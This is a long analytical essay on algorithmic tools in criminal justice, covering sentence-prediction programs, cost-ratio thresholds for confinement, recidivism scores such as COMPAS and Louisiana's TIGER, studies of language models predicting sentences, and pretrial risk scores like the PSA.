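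Chiao expects sentences to cluster more tightly around the mean. That should please critics of judicial discretion, who dislike arbitrary differences, without alarming its defenders, since judges don't have to follow the program's predictions. He also argues that the tool would be useful even if nobody knows which purposes of punishment are legitimate. A program can predict which sentences judges would consider proportionate without a theory of why, and nobody has to specify how much a confession or an earlier conviction should count.

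The proposal is much more modest than replacing judges, and it addresses a real injustice. If two people did the same thing, one should not serve two years and the other four because they had different judges. Chiao's prediction that judges' sentences will converge is an empirical claim, but Ryberg finds it plausible, since judges differ partly because they do not know what sentences their colleagues give. He accepts it for the sake of argument and asks whether convergence would be an improvement.

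### Narrowing sentences around the wrong term

Ryberg distinguishes the mean sentence that courts give for an offence from the sentence the offence morally warrants. Pulling sentences towards the mean makes them more just if the two are equal, but not necessarily if they differ. Retributivists who want shorter sentences think the two differ, so by their own theory they have no clear reason to welcome a program that does this. This problem would remain even if the records of past sentences were free of racial or other bias.

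In the worked example, the right sentence is 12 months. The judges' sentences exceed it by 36 months on average, both before and after they see the prediction. The person who would have served 120 months serves 36 fewer, but three others together serve 36 more, and nobody now gets the right sentence.

This result depends on where Ω lies. If the right sentence were 24 months, inside the range of existing sentences, the average error would fall from 28.8 to 24 months. Ryberg's objection is therefore strongest when nearly all sentences for a crime are too long or nearly all are too short.

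It also depends on treating every excess month as equally bad. Ryberg considers the alternative, that each excess month is worse than the one before, and says that to his knowledge nobody has defended it. But Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, reports that many theories of just sentencing do treat the wrong as growing faster than the number of months. If it grew with the square of the excess, the total wrong in the example would fall by about 40% when the judges converge, because the ten-year sentence accounts for most of it. The first months in prison may instead do the most damage, since that is when people lose jobs and homes. In that case, the person whose term rose from 12 months to 30 has a stronger complaint.

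A defender of Chiao can reply that relative proportionality matters as well as absolute proportionality. Even if everyone is punished too harshly, it is worse if some people get far longer sentences than others for the same crime. Ryberg answers by asking how to combine the two. If relative proportionality always comes first, then once one person has received 20 years for a minor theft, the next minor thief must get 20 years too, even if two months' probation would be right. If absolute proportionality always comes first, a reform that made the average sentence slightly less excessive would be worth having even if it made sentences for the same crime very unequal. The remaining option is to weigh one against the other, and Ryberg says that nobody has worked out how.

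I think of no exact exchange rate either, but people often make sound judgements between values without one.

A patient can prefer a slightly less effective drug with much milder side effects without a formula for weighing effectiveness against side effects. The 12-month example requires no trade-off, because the average excess is the same before and after, so anyone who gives equal treatment even a little weight should prefer the narrower spread. The reply does not settle cases that require a trade-off between equality and average severity, such as a reform that lowers sentences but increases the differences between judges.

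Another reply is that people who see similar offenders get different sentences may lose respect for the courts, so convergence could do good even if the average sentence is wrong. Ryberg points out that people have to notice the differences first. They probably will if courts punish a minority group more harshly, but scattered differences between judges are harder to see. Someone who judges punishment by its effects may even favour some differences, for example because one of two burglars is more dangerous. Researchers would therefore have to study court by court whether convergence raises public confidence.

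Chiao later argued that the program should be compared with present practice rather than with an ideal that no court has reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a reply to him, accepts that small improvements are worth having but says that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what it should move towards. That seems right, although a rough idea may be enough. For example, someone who is sure only that the right sentence is below 36 months has a reason to prefer a program that shows judges 24 months to one that shows them 48.

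### Actual sentences, ideal sentences and rules written by hand

If the recorded sentences are wrong, developers could replace them with the right ones, but Ryberg thinks this leads to a dilemma. A database of actual sentences is practical, but it may only make courts repeat the same mistakes more consistently. A database of ideal sentences would guide judges towards the right sentences, but somebody would first have to decide how severely to punish each crime, and judges would then have to work out the right sentence in a great many cases. A small database would not be enough, because it might group professional bank robbers with purse snatchers. And no court system would adopt the ideal sentences if they differed greatly from those the legislature had approved.

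Something similar happened when a commission wrote the United States Sentencing Guidelines in the 1980s. Donohue recounts that one draft, by the commissioner Paul Robinson, set punishments according to his own views of what crimes deserved. Stephen Breyer, another commissioner and later a Supreme Court justice, called the draft unworkable, and the final version drew more on data about past practice. Even so, defence lawyers complained that punishments became harsher under the Guidelines, especially in combination with the mandatory minimums Congress had set for drug crimes.

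As a middle course, developers could train a program on actual sentences and then shorten every sentence it predicts by, say, a third. This would keep the courts' ranking of crimes, including any mistakes in it. It would need no new database, but a legislature would still have to approve the cut.

Thomsen rejects learning from past sentences altogether. He argues that machine learning predicts rain well because weather records show whether it rained. Court records show what sentence a person got, but not what sentence would have been just. He also thinks there is good reason to believe that courts overpunish, often dramatically. He would have programmers write the rules by hand from a theory of just sentencing. The program's output would normally be the sentence, but judges would still decide the inputs, such as whether there were mitigating circumstances.

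Since philosophers disagree about the right theory, Thomsen suggests mixing several. Suppose the programmers give three theories a 45%, 30% and 25% chance of being true, and the theories recommend 30, 180 and 135 days. The weighted average is about 101 days. Thomsen says this simple version assumes that a day's deviation matters equally under every theory. But the best compromise again depends on the loss function. If a day too many is as bad as a day too few, the best compromise is the weighted median, 135 days, not the average. If a day too many is twice as bad, it is 30 days. Somebody still has to choose the loss function when the rules are written by hand, but the choice is explicit.

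Writing the rules may also be harder than Thomsen suggests. *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) warns that programs may fail to capture judges' nuanced knowledge and so impose sentences that are too harsh or too soft. Freiberger reports that the British study group of lawyers and mathematicians found no ready way to turn fairness into an algorithm. One of its members, the law lecturer Elizabeth Tiarks, cites an offender who seriously injured someone with a hammer. The trial court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment, but the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison because its judges took a different view of the sentence's purpose. A programmer would have to choose between those views in advance, while the training data for a program that predicts final sentences would include only the prison term.

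Thomsen's own main worry is political. He thinks politicians in many countries win support by appealing to poorly informed demands for harsher punishment, and that judges soften the results. Rules written under those conditions would probably be at least as severe as existing law, with no judge to moderate them. He concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but may be better left untried.

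### Language models and the average judge

General language models can predict sentences without special training, and two University of Haifa studies published in 2026 compared them with judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. They prompted the models with no examples, with a few examples, and with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark for accuracy, and every model deviated less from it than the judges did.

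The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence and call their benchmark "conservative". They reason that a model that beats the judges on this measure is closer to any plausible correct answer. This reasoning has some merit, because when some judges are too harsh and others too lenient, averaging their sentences cancels part of their errors. The mean is therefore never further from the right sentence than the judges' sentences are on average. In the worked example, if the right term is 36 months, the mean of 48 is off by 12 months, while the five judges are off by an average of 26.4.

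But the judges' errors don't cancel out when they all err in the same direction. If the right term is 12 months, the mean is off by 36 months, and the judges are also off by 36 months on average. A model whose answers are close to the mean can then do worse than the judges. For example, a model that always answered 55 months would look far more accurate than the judges, because it would be only 7 months from the mean, while they are 28.8 months from it on average. But it would miss the right term by 43 months, compared with their average of 36.

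The benchmark also favours consistency, whatever its source. A fixed answer of 48 months would beat four of the five judges and tie with the fifth. So the result is good evidence that the models can consistently reproduce the typical severity of these judges in these two cases. It cannot show that this severity was right, which Ryberg doubts. Two cases are too few to show how the models would handle a burglary or a drug offence.

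*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, used real cases instead. The models' predictions correlated strongly with the sentences courts had imposed, and results agreed closely between models and between repeated runs of the same model. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph posted the data (*AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*) in October 2024, so the models are at least two years old and current ones may do better.

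A strong correlation alone would be little evidence about severity, because predictions exactly twice as long as the real sentences would correlate with them perfectly. The pilot study's more important finding is therefore that the models' sentences were about as severe as the judges'. Neither result guarantees accuracy in a particular case. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Chinese cases, the best general model without special training picked the right band only about 38% of the time, less often than a simple word-counting program did in the larger dataset.

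## Recidivism scores and the decision to confine

Developers build recidivism tools from data on what happened to people after their sentences, not on the sentences they received. Norms of imprisonment therefore come in later, when someone decides how high a score must be to confine a person.

### What counts as reoffending

To build a recidivism tool, developers take the files of people who left prison or began probation and note which of them were rearrested within a fixed period, usually two or three years. They then look for the combination of age, criminal record and other facts that best separates those who were rearrested from the rest.

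Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, has built several such tools. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (2009), Berk, Sherman and colleagues tried to predict which people under supervision in Philadelphia would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Among the 30,000 cases they used to build the model, only 322 people (1.1%) were charged. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of simple splits, such as whether they are under 23 and then whether they have an earlier felony conviction. Age mattered most to the forecasts, followed by the age at which a person first came before an adult court.

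Berk and colleagues used charges rather than convictions because convictions come late and frightened witnesses in Philadelphia often fail to appear. But fewer than half of the city's murders seem to have led to an arrest, so the model partly predicts whom the police will catch. The problem is worse for lesser crimes, which victims often do not report. The best-known dispute about these tools concerns COMPAS, a commercial product used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer answered that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both findings can be true, and when the police rearrest one group more often than another, an imperfect tool generally cannot be fair by both measures.

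Developers can also observe rearrests only among people who have been released. Laqueur and Copus (2024), in *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, predicted any arrest, and any arrest for a violent felony, within three years for people paroled in New York between 2012 and 2015. They had no such arrest data for people the board kept in prison. If a board rarely releases a certain kind of prisoner, as is true of some people serving life, a model has few cases from which to learn what those prisoners would do after release.

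### From a probability to a threshold

Anyone who uses a risk score to decide whether to confine a person has to weigh two possible mistakes: a false positive, which is confining someone who would not have reoffended, and a false negative, which is releasing someone who does. If a false negative is counted as k times as bad as a false positive, k is called the cost ratio.

Let p be the chance that a person will reoffend if released. Releasing them has an expected cost of p × k, and confining them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Confinement is the cheaper choice when

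pk > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + k)

The statistician Paul Seed set out this rule in a letter about the Philadelphia model, *The use of cost information when defining critical values for prediction* (2009). The threshold is about 9% with a cost ratio of 10, 50% with a ratio of 1, and about 91% with a ratio of 1/10. A ratio of 1/10 resembles the usual attitude to criminal trials, and a ratio of 10 reverses it. The English jurist William Blackstone expressed the usual attitude in the 18th century when he wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

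Suppose a parole board has accurate scores for 1,000 prisoners. Of these, 400 have a 5% chance of reoffending, 300 have a 15% chance, 200 have a 40% chance and 100 have a 60% chance. If the board released them all, 205 would reoffend. The table shows what happens under each ratio.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Confined | Confined but would not have reoffended | Released and reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
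| 10 | 9% | 600 | 415 | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 40 | 145 |
| 1/10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 205 |

The scores and their accuracy are the same in every row. The board confines 600 people or none, depending on how bad it considers a crime compared with a needless imprisonment.

A threshold of t also implies a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t. A board that refuses parole to everyone with a predicted risk above 20% therefore treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive, even if it has never discussed the matter. Berk, in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions*, complains that parole forecasters had almost always treated the two mistakes as equally bad without saying so.

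For the Philadelphia model, Berk and colleagues asked officials at the probation and parole department to choose a ratio of false positives to false negatives, and the officials chose about 10 to 1. Berk has used 20 to 1 in other work on people under supervision. Americans who have to choose a ratio also tend to accept more false positives than false negatives, but at a lower ratio than existing tools use.

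The Philadelphia officials made their choice because false positives did not trouble them much. A false positive meant only that someone would get closer supervision and more services than necessary, which might do the person good anyway. Berk and colleagues state that the forecasts were not for deciding who should go back to prison. When they tested the model on fresh cases, it flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 later faced a charge of homicide or attempted homicide and 2,193 did not. If the city had locked up all 2,340 for the two years, then for each charge it prevented, people who were not going to face one would have spent a total of about 30 years in prison. A ratio of false positives to true positives that seems reasonable for closer supervision may be far too high for imprisonment.

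Seed objected that the model did not follow even the 10 to 1 ratio properly. Berk and colleagues had tuned it to produce roughly ten false positives for every false negative, but a ratio of errors is different from a ratio of costs. In the example of 1,000 prisoners, a cost ratio of 10 leads to 415 false positives and 20 false negatives, or about 21 to 1. In Philadelphia, only 6.3% of the people flagged in the test went on to face a charge, below the 9% threshold implied by a 10 to 1 cost ratio. Weighted by the department's own ratio, the errors from using the model came to 4,173 units, compared with 3,450 from flagging nobody. The model was worth using only if missing a future killer was at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Seed thought the department might have set its ratio too low, so he was not arguing for leniency.

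Agencies can change a tool's results without changing its model. The American Civil Liberties Union's *What if Algorithms Worked For Accused People, Instead of Against Them?* gives an example from the pandemic, when the federal Bureau of Prisons moved the thresholds on its own tool. This reduced the number of medically vulnerable prisoners eligible for release, even though the prisoners had not become more dangerous.

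### Counting the cost for everyone confined

The formula counts confinement as a harm only when it turns out to have been unnecessary. The expected harm of confining a person is therefore 1 − p, which shrinks as the risk rises and reaches zero for someone who is certain to reoffend. A court could hold that person for 20 years to prevent one shoplifting, and the formula would count no harm from the confinement.

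Everyone at sentencing or parole is guilty of something, including the people who will never offend again. A defender of the formula might argue that guilt for the past crime makes the harm of confinement irrelevant. That would apply equally to people who will reoffend and people who won't, so the board would have no reason to spare anyone. The formula separates the two groups only by crimes that nobody has yet committed. Even a retributivist who favours severe sentences should find that odd, because both groups may deserve the same punishment.

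The correction is simple. If confinement costs 1 unit for everyone, the board should confine a person when pk > 1, that is, when

p > 1/k

With a cost ratio of 10, the threshold rises from 9% to 10%, and the board in the example still confines 600 people. With a ratio of 2, it rises from 33% to 50%, and the number confined falls from 300 to 100. With a ratio of 1, it rises from 50% to 100%, and the board confines nobody. The omission therefore matters most to people who think imprisonment and the predicted crime are about equally bad. Someone who thinks confining a future offender is a smaller loss than confining a person who would not offend can give it a weight w between 0 and 1. The threshold is then 1/(1 + k − w), which lies between the other two.

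Researchers can estimate the costs instead of asking officials for a ratio. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) estimates that a year's confinement costs society about $92,000, mostly in taxpayers' money and the prisoner's lost liberty. Lewis and Usmani used costs of $7 million for a murder and $40,000 for an assault. At those figures, a 1.3% chance of preventing a murder would justify a year in prison, but even certainty of preventing one assault would not, because the assault costs less than half as much as the year.

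Both sets of figures are rough, and a person who commits one assault may commit several. Still, a tool that predicts "any arrest" can give the same score to a likely murderer and a likely shoplifter, and no single threshold can be right for both. Some developers therefore predict violent and other arrests separately.

Each extra year of confinement adds to its burden, but the score covers only the first two or three years after release. *Punishing Risk* (2018) points out that the people who created these tools explicitly warned that they had not designed them for deciding how long a sentence should be. A high score for the man convicted of his third burglary is some evidence about what he would do next year, but poor evidence about what he would do in the last ten years of a 20-year term. Roodman relies on arrest data from Washington, DC, in the 1970s, which suggest that about 8% of active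 offenders in their thirties give up crime each year, and more after their early forties. At 8% a year, only 43% of those active at 30 would still be active at 40. A court that gave the burglar a 20-year term at 30 based on his present score would be assuming that his risk of offending would be the same at 50.

### What the score leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of rearrest would cover only one consequence of release. It would omit crime inside prison, for example. If a man assaults his cellmate instead of a stranger, the police may never record an arrest, and a tool built on arrests outside prison will not count the assault. Roodman notes that researchers have hardly studied crime in prison and that official statistics probably undercount it. Estimates of incapacitation usually count only crime outside prison.

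The forecast also leaves out the harm to the prisoner and to the prisoner's family, who lose a parent or a wage. *The Impact of Incarceration on Employment, Earnings, and Tax Filing*, by Garin, Koustas and colleagues, compares people in two American states and estimates that a year-long sentence reduces earnings over the next five years by 13%, with no lasting loss after that. The harm to earnings is smaller than many critics expected, partly because the people in the data would have earned only about $5,000 a year on average if the court had spared them prison. Imprisonment seems to do more lasting damage to education and savings, since it reduces college enrolment and asset ownership even when earnings recover.

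A correct prediction that a drug dealer would sell drugs again does not mean that imprisoning the dealer will reduce the supply of drugs, because somebody else may take over the sales. Roodman cites an estimate by the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt that a fifteenfold rise in the number of people imprisoned for drug crimes between 1980 and 2000 raised the street price of cocaine by only 5–15%. Burglars and car thieves are less likely to be replaced, so imprisoning one probably prevents more crime.

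Recidivism scores also leave out some reasons for confining a person. They ignore whether the punishment would deter other people and what the person deserves for what they did. A court that confined only people likely to reoffend would have to release a man who had killed his wife but was unlikely to commit another crime.

Finally, the score does not show how prison affects a person's likelihood of offending. The Philadelphia model used earlier jail and prison terms as inputs. If imprisonment makes people more likely to offend, a first term raises the next score, and the higher score then gives a board a reason to confine the person again. The threshold formula is based on the assumption that confinement prevents the predicted crime and changes nothing afterwards, so it understates the benefit of imprisonment if prison makes people less likely to offend.

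### Whether imprisonment prevents crime

Imprisoning people prevents some crime while they are inside. In 2011, California began to confine fewer people convicted of non-violent and less serious offences. Roodman tentatively estimates that each year of confinement avoided led to 6.7 more property crimes in the state, including 1.2 car thefts. Anyone who argues for releasing such people has to accept an increase in property crime of about that size, at least in the short run.

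Prison's effect on offending after release is harder to measure, because courts give longer sentences to people who were already more likely to reoffend. The best studies compare similar people whom chance has treated differently, such as defendants in some courts who are randomly assigned to severe or lenient judges. Roodman found five studies that measured both this effect and the crime prevented during confinement in the same place. Four concluded that prison increased later offending enough to cancel out the crime it had prevented. In Washington, DC, drug defendants assigned to severe judges were at least as likely to be rearrested within four years as those assigned to lenient ones, even though they had spent more of that time locked up.

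Roodman's best estimate is that, at the margin in the United States, more imprisonment has no net effect on crime. He wrote the review for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was funding campaigns to reduce imprisonment, and he acknowledges that this might make him look biased. He therefore made the strongest case he could for the other side, taking the studies that favour prison at face value. On that reading, the extra crime from releasing people would cost between $22,000 and $92,000 for each year of confinement avoided, so even in the worst case, releasing people would roughly break even. He also reran the data from eight studies and found significant problems in seven. This is a reason to distrust the whole literature, including the parts he agrees with.

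Petrich, Pratt and colleagues combined 116 studies that compared custody with sanctions such as probation in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (2021). On average, custody had no effect on reoffending or slightly increased it, and they found no conditions under which it reduced reoffending. They call this a "criminological fact", which seems too strong because many of the studies adjusted only for known differences between prisoners and probationers, and because the average could be near zero even if some prisons help people and others harm them.

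The strongest recent evidence in favour of imprisonment comes from North Carolina, where a points system for past convictions largely determines the sentence. One more point can make prison much more likely. For first-degree burglary, for example, a fifth point raises the chance of imprisonment by 30 percentage points, and that point may depend on whether a court dealt with two old misdemeanours in the same week. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?*, compared people on either side of such jumps. A year in prison reduced the chance of an arrest for any new offence within five years of sentencing by 13%, and for a violent offence by 22%. It reduced the chance of a return to prison by 44% within three years, 29% within five and 21% within eight.

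The two results conflict less than they appear to. Rose and Shem-Tov counted from the day of sentencing, so their figures include the months when people were in prison and could not be arrested outside. Between three and eight years after sentencing, people who had gone to prison offended at the same monthly rate as those who had not. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from incapacitation. More importantly, prison did not make people offend more afterwards, which is where the North Carolina result differs from the studies Roodman trusted most.

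The effect of imprisonment on reoffending may really differ from place to place. Rose and Shem-Tov report that studies using similar methods found that imprisonment reduced reoffending in Norway and Ohio but increased it in Harris County, Texas. Loeffler and Nagin, in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*, also conclude that effects vary between institutions and between countries. They write that the estimated effect of imprisonment after conviction has changed little, although researchers now have many more good studies. Most of the better studies find little effect in either direction. The evidence of harm is clearer for jail before trial.

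None of this gives much support to long sentences. Rose and Shem-Tov estimate that the first year in prison reduced reoffending about twice as much as the second or third. They calculate that for moderately serious crimes such as robbery and theft, a state could halve the average sentence, send nearly everyone to prison for at least three months, and possibly reduce returns to prison by about 3.5 percentage points without spending more. Supporters of prison and opponents of long sentences could both welcome that plan, though the opponents would have to accept many more people going to prison.

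An older experiment gives slightly more support to longer terms. In 1970, California released a random group of prisoners six months early. Within two years of release, 11.2% of them were back in prison, compared with 8.0% of those who served their full time. The difference could be due to chance, and a six-month reduction is little evidence of how a ten-year term compares with a 20-year one.

To include this evidence in the threshold, suppose confinement prevents only a fraction d of the expected harm. If everyone's confinement counts as a cost, the board should confine a person when p > 1/(dk). With a cost ratio of 10 and confinement that prevents all the harm, the threshold is 10%. If a year in prison prevents 22% of violent reoffending, as in North Carolina, the threshold rises to 45%, and the board in the example should confine 100 people instead of 600. If the net effect is zero, as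 Roodman believes, it should confine nobody on grounds of risk. The 45% is only an illustration, because the 22% is an average over several kinds of offender, and Rose and Shem-Tov think prison has larger effects on the people who now get the longest terms. But assuming that a confined person's crime disappears affects the number of prisoners about as much as the choice of cost ratio does.

### Virginia, Pennsylvania and Louisiana

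Judges in Virginia receive a risk score for some people convicted of drug offences, fraud and larceny. If the score is low, the state recommends an alternative to prison or jail, such as probation. If it is high, the ordinary sentencing guidelines apply. Many state legislatures consult the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), the code's 2017 revision also urges courts to use risk scores to divert lower-risk defendants.

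Yi-Jen Ho, a management researcher, led a study of more than 50,000 of these convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the recommendations made low-risk people 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Their jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration, compared with nearly 26% when judges overrode it and incarcerated them. Ho takes this as a sign that following the tool reduces reoffending, but the gap may also exist because judges correctly identified people who were riskier than their scores.

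Ho found that judges declined the recommended alternative more often for low-scoring Black defendants, who served about a month longer on average than similar white defendants. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, two economists who also studied Virginia, judged the tool less favourably in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. They found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores but longer ones to people with high scores, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whose youth raises their scores, because they thought young people less to blame. These judges refused to let incapacitation override desert. The article *Judging Risk* treats officials' frequent failure to use such tools consistently as a problem, but some departures from the score may serve another purpose of punishment.

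Lewis (2022), in *Risk-Based Sentencing and the Principles of Punishment*, argues that reformers should concentrate on the least advantaged offenders, who tend to be the most likely to reoffend. A tool like Virginia's, which diverts only low-risk people, passes them over. It also leaves the ordinary sentence unexamined, since someone with a high score still gets the sentence the guidelines prescribe.

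Pennsylvania's parole board began to receive forecasts from one of Berk's models, which predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. Some early forecasts arrived too late for the hearing, and those cases served as a comparison group. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk 2016) reports that the board paroled 62% of prisoners at their first hearing when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one, a difference Berk considers too small to matter. The forecasts had more effect on which prisoners were paroled than on how many. Among prisoners serving time for non-violent offences who had a reliable forecast of violence, the board paroled 54% when it had not seen the forecast and 39% when it had. Among prisoners serving time for violent offences, the same forecast made almost no difference.

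New York's parole board released well over a third of the non-violent prisoners whom the model had reliably marked as future violent offenders. It also kept in prison more than a quarter of those with a reliable forecast of no arrest. Boards may have good reasons to refuse release in such cases, but Laqueur and Copus think New York's often did not. They used the risk scores as evidence against confinement, concluding that the state was holding many low-risk people past their minimum sentences.

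Under a 2024 law, Louisiana's parole board can hear a prisoner's case only if a state tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Gain Enhanced Reentry) rates the prisoner as low risk. The state originally used the tool to match prisoners with rehabilitation programmes. It relies heavily on facts that prisoners cannot change, such as their age at first arrest, and ignores what they have done in prison. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who could no longer seek parole because the tool had rated him a moderate risk.

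The tools in Virginia and Louisiana use similar information, but a score above the threshold has very different consequences. In Virginia, a person with such a score gets the sentence they would normally have received, unless the judge responds to the score by lengthening it. In Louisiana, the person loses a hearing at which a board could have considered their age, health and conduct. A false positive there may keep someone in prison years longer, with no hearing at which an official could notice the mistake. The legislators who wrote that rule applied a norm of incapacitation, and applied it severely by withholding release from people at moderate risk as well as those at high risk. More accurate scores would change which prisoners the rule excludes but would not make it less severe.

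### Tools that look for excessive sentences

Researchers have also used the same methods on behalf of defendants. *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) estimates the risk that the American federal courts pose to a defendant. Its model first uses facts that ought to matter legally, such as the offence and the criminal record, to predict a sentence, and marks the actual sentences that are especially long compared with the prediction. It then uses facts that ought not to matter, such as the defendant's race or the party of the president who appointed the judge, to predict who will receive one of those long sentences.

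The ACLU, which took part in the work, says the model predicts about as accurately as the risk tools courts already use. It suggests that public defenders could use the results in plea bargaining, and that prisoners could cite them when asking a court for a shorter sentence or the president for clemency. The list of candidates includes people convicted of violent crimes, whom most reforms leave out. The developers had to choose how long a sentence must be to count as excessive and how high a probability counts as high risk. The ACLU calls both of these policy choices, and hopes that anyone who objects to them will also object to the thresholds in ordinary risk tools.

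The model identifies excessive sentences by comparing them with other sentences. If courts in one state usually give 20 years for a third burglary, a 20-year term will not stand out, even if the burglar deserves far less. The model can help someone who got 30 years when others got 20, which is worth doing, but like the sentence predictors Ryberg criticises, it cannot show that 20 years is too long.

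A change in the law can provide a benchmark independent of the average. California's "three strikes" law once allowed a life sentence for almost any felony if the person had two earlier serious or violent convictions. Voters narrowed it in 2012 and let many of those prisoners apply for shorter terms. Redo.io, a non-profit, searches prison records for people serving long sentences for less serious offences and refers them to public defenders and prosecutors, who can ask a court to reconsider the sentence. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026), by Redo.io's founder, describes a related service that uses 95,000 state prison records to prepare evidence under California's Racial Justice Act of 2020. The Act lets people challenge a sentence by showing that courts in the same county punished similar people of another race less severely.

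A lawyer chooses a group of comparable cases, such as robberies with a gun in one county. Ordinary software then compares how often people of each race received a particular penalty. If 30 of 100 Black defendants received it and 20 of 100 white defendants did, the relative risk is 1.5. The language model GPT-5-mini writes up the results as a report for the lawyer to check. It does none of the calculation, because similar models had often made statistical mistakes in earlier tests.

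In a test of 30 such reports, human reviewers gave the model about 0.80 out of 1 for explaining how uncertain the estimates were, but only 0.61 for explaining whether the samples were large and balanced enough. The lower score matters because a prosecutor will attack a small sample first, which could hurt a client. The model is also instructed to attribute racial gaps to systemic factors and not to inherent criminal behaviour. That may usually be right, but the data alone cannot establish it. They contain only convictions that led to prison, so they omit everyone who received probation for the same crime, including the most lenient sentences a prisoner might want to cite.

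Finding a case is also far from enough to change a sentence. Komarla cites a state committee that could find only three cases in which a trial court had held a full hearing and ruled on a statistical claim under the Act. In two of the three, the court rejected the expert's method and the prisoner lost.

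## Pretrial detention and the use of risk scores

Judges in many American courts also see a risk score when they decide whether an arrested person will wait for trial at home or in jail. The most widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with money from the foundation now called Arnold Ventures. The PSA turns nine facts about a person's age, charge and record into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags people with a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. Race and sex are not among the nine facts.

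### One man's bail hearing

WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) follows Eddie Armstrong, a 27-year-old with three misdemeanour cases pending in Dane County, Wisconsin. One case came from a fight in May 2018 in which, according to the criminal complaint, Armstrong threw his fiancée to the floor, punched her and took her phone when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. He spent 11 days in jail before his bail hearing.

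*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how county staff prepared for these hearings. Each morning they received a list of new arrivals from the jail, looked up each person's record and entered it into the PSA program. The program uses a public formula that adds up points. On the scale for missing court, Armstrong's pending charges would count for one point and a missed court date in the past two years for two more, and three points convert to a score of 4. On the scale for new arrests, the pending charges count for three points and the missed date for one, and four points convert to a score of 3. Armstrong's printout showed these two scores and no flag for violence.

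The hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes. At Armstrong's, a law intern for the district attorney asked for $300 in cash bail, which his lawyer doubted he could raise. The public defender asked for a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money paid in advance. The assessment printout recommended a signature bond with no conditions. The court commissioner, who handles these hearings as a judicial officer, said it was a close call and followed the recommendation.

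Two months later Armstrong came to court with no new crimes on his record. In October he missed his sentencing because he had the wrong time, but he turned up later that day. The court eventually gave him 30 days for theft and disorderly conduct and dismissed the other charges.

### The table behind the recommendation

Armstrong's recommendation came from a table that matches each pair of scores, in this case a 4 and a 3, to a suggested decision. The PSA's points are the same everywhere, but each place writes its own table. Greiner and colleagues list local values, state law and available resources among the factors that shape it. If resources count, a county with a full jail may write a more lenient table than its neighbour, even if the people its police arrest are no less risky.

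The table in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* is stricter than Dane County's for someone like Armstrong. With scores of 4 and 3, he would have gone home under standard supervision, with a face-to-face meeting every month. A second recent missed court date would have raised his scores to 5 and 4 and the number of meetings to two a month. If he had also had a violence flag, the city would have recommended a hearing on whether to detain him.

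Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that promotes the PSA, advises in *Promoting Success* that these tables should never include detention. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, it argues that jailing someone before trial requires robust due process first. It also advises against including money bail in the tables, but admits that many places do.

Dane County was one of them, and cash bail was also the usual way to detain people there. Greiner and colleagues report that Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail was so burdensome that nobody used it. A commissioner who did not want to release a person instead set a cash amount, knowing that a high one might keep that person in jail until the case ended. Recommending cash bail for a poor defendant could therefore amount to recommending detention.

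Some tables combine the risk level with the seriousness of the charge, as in a sample from Mesa County, Colorado, reproduced by the Bureau of Justice Assistance. Two people with the same score can then get different recommendations because one is accused of a more serious crime. That may be sensible, because a repeat of the more serious crime would do more harm, but it is a judgement about whom to detain and is not part of the score. The Center for Justice Innovation's *As AI Shapes the Future, Courts Can Learn from the Past* (2026) recommends that officials decide what they want a risk tool to achieve before designing the policy around it.

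### What detained people would have done

The people who write a table need to know how often defendants with each score miss court or commit new crimes. Court records show this only for defendants who were free. In Kentucky, during the first 18 months of the PSA, 85.2% of released defendants came to court and 98.9% had no new violent crime, according to WisContext. Nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects the validation studies that promoters of the PSA cite, since these compare scores with the behaviour of released defendants.

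The direction of the error is hard to guess. If judges detained people for good reasons missing from the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom, those detained would be riskier than released people with the same score. If judges detained people because they could not afford bail, those detained might be no riskier.

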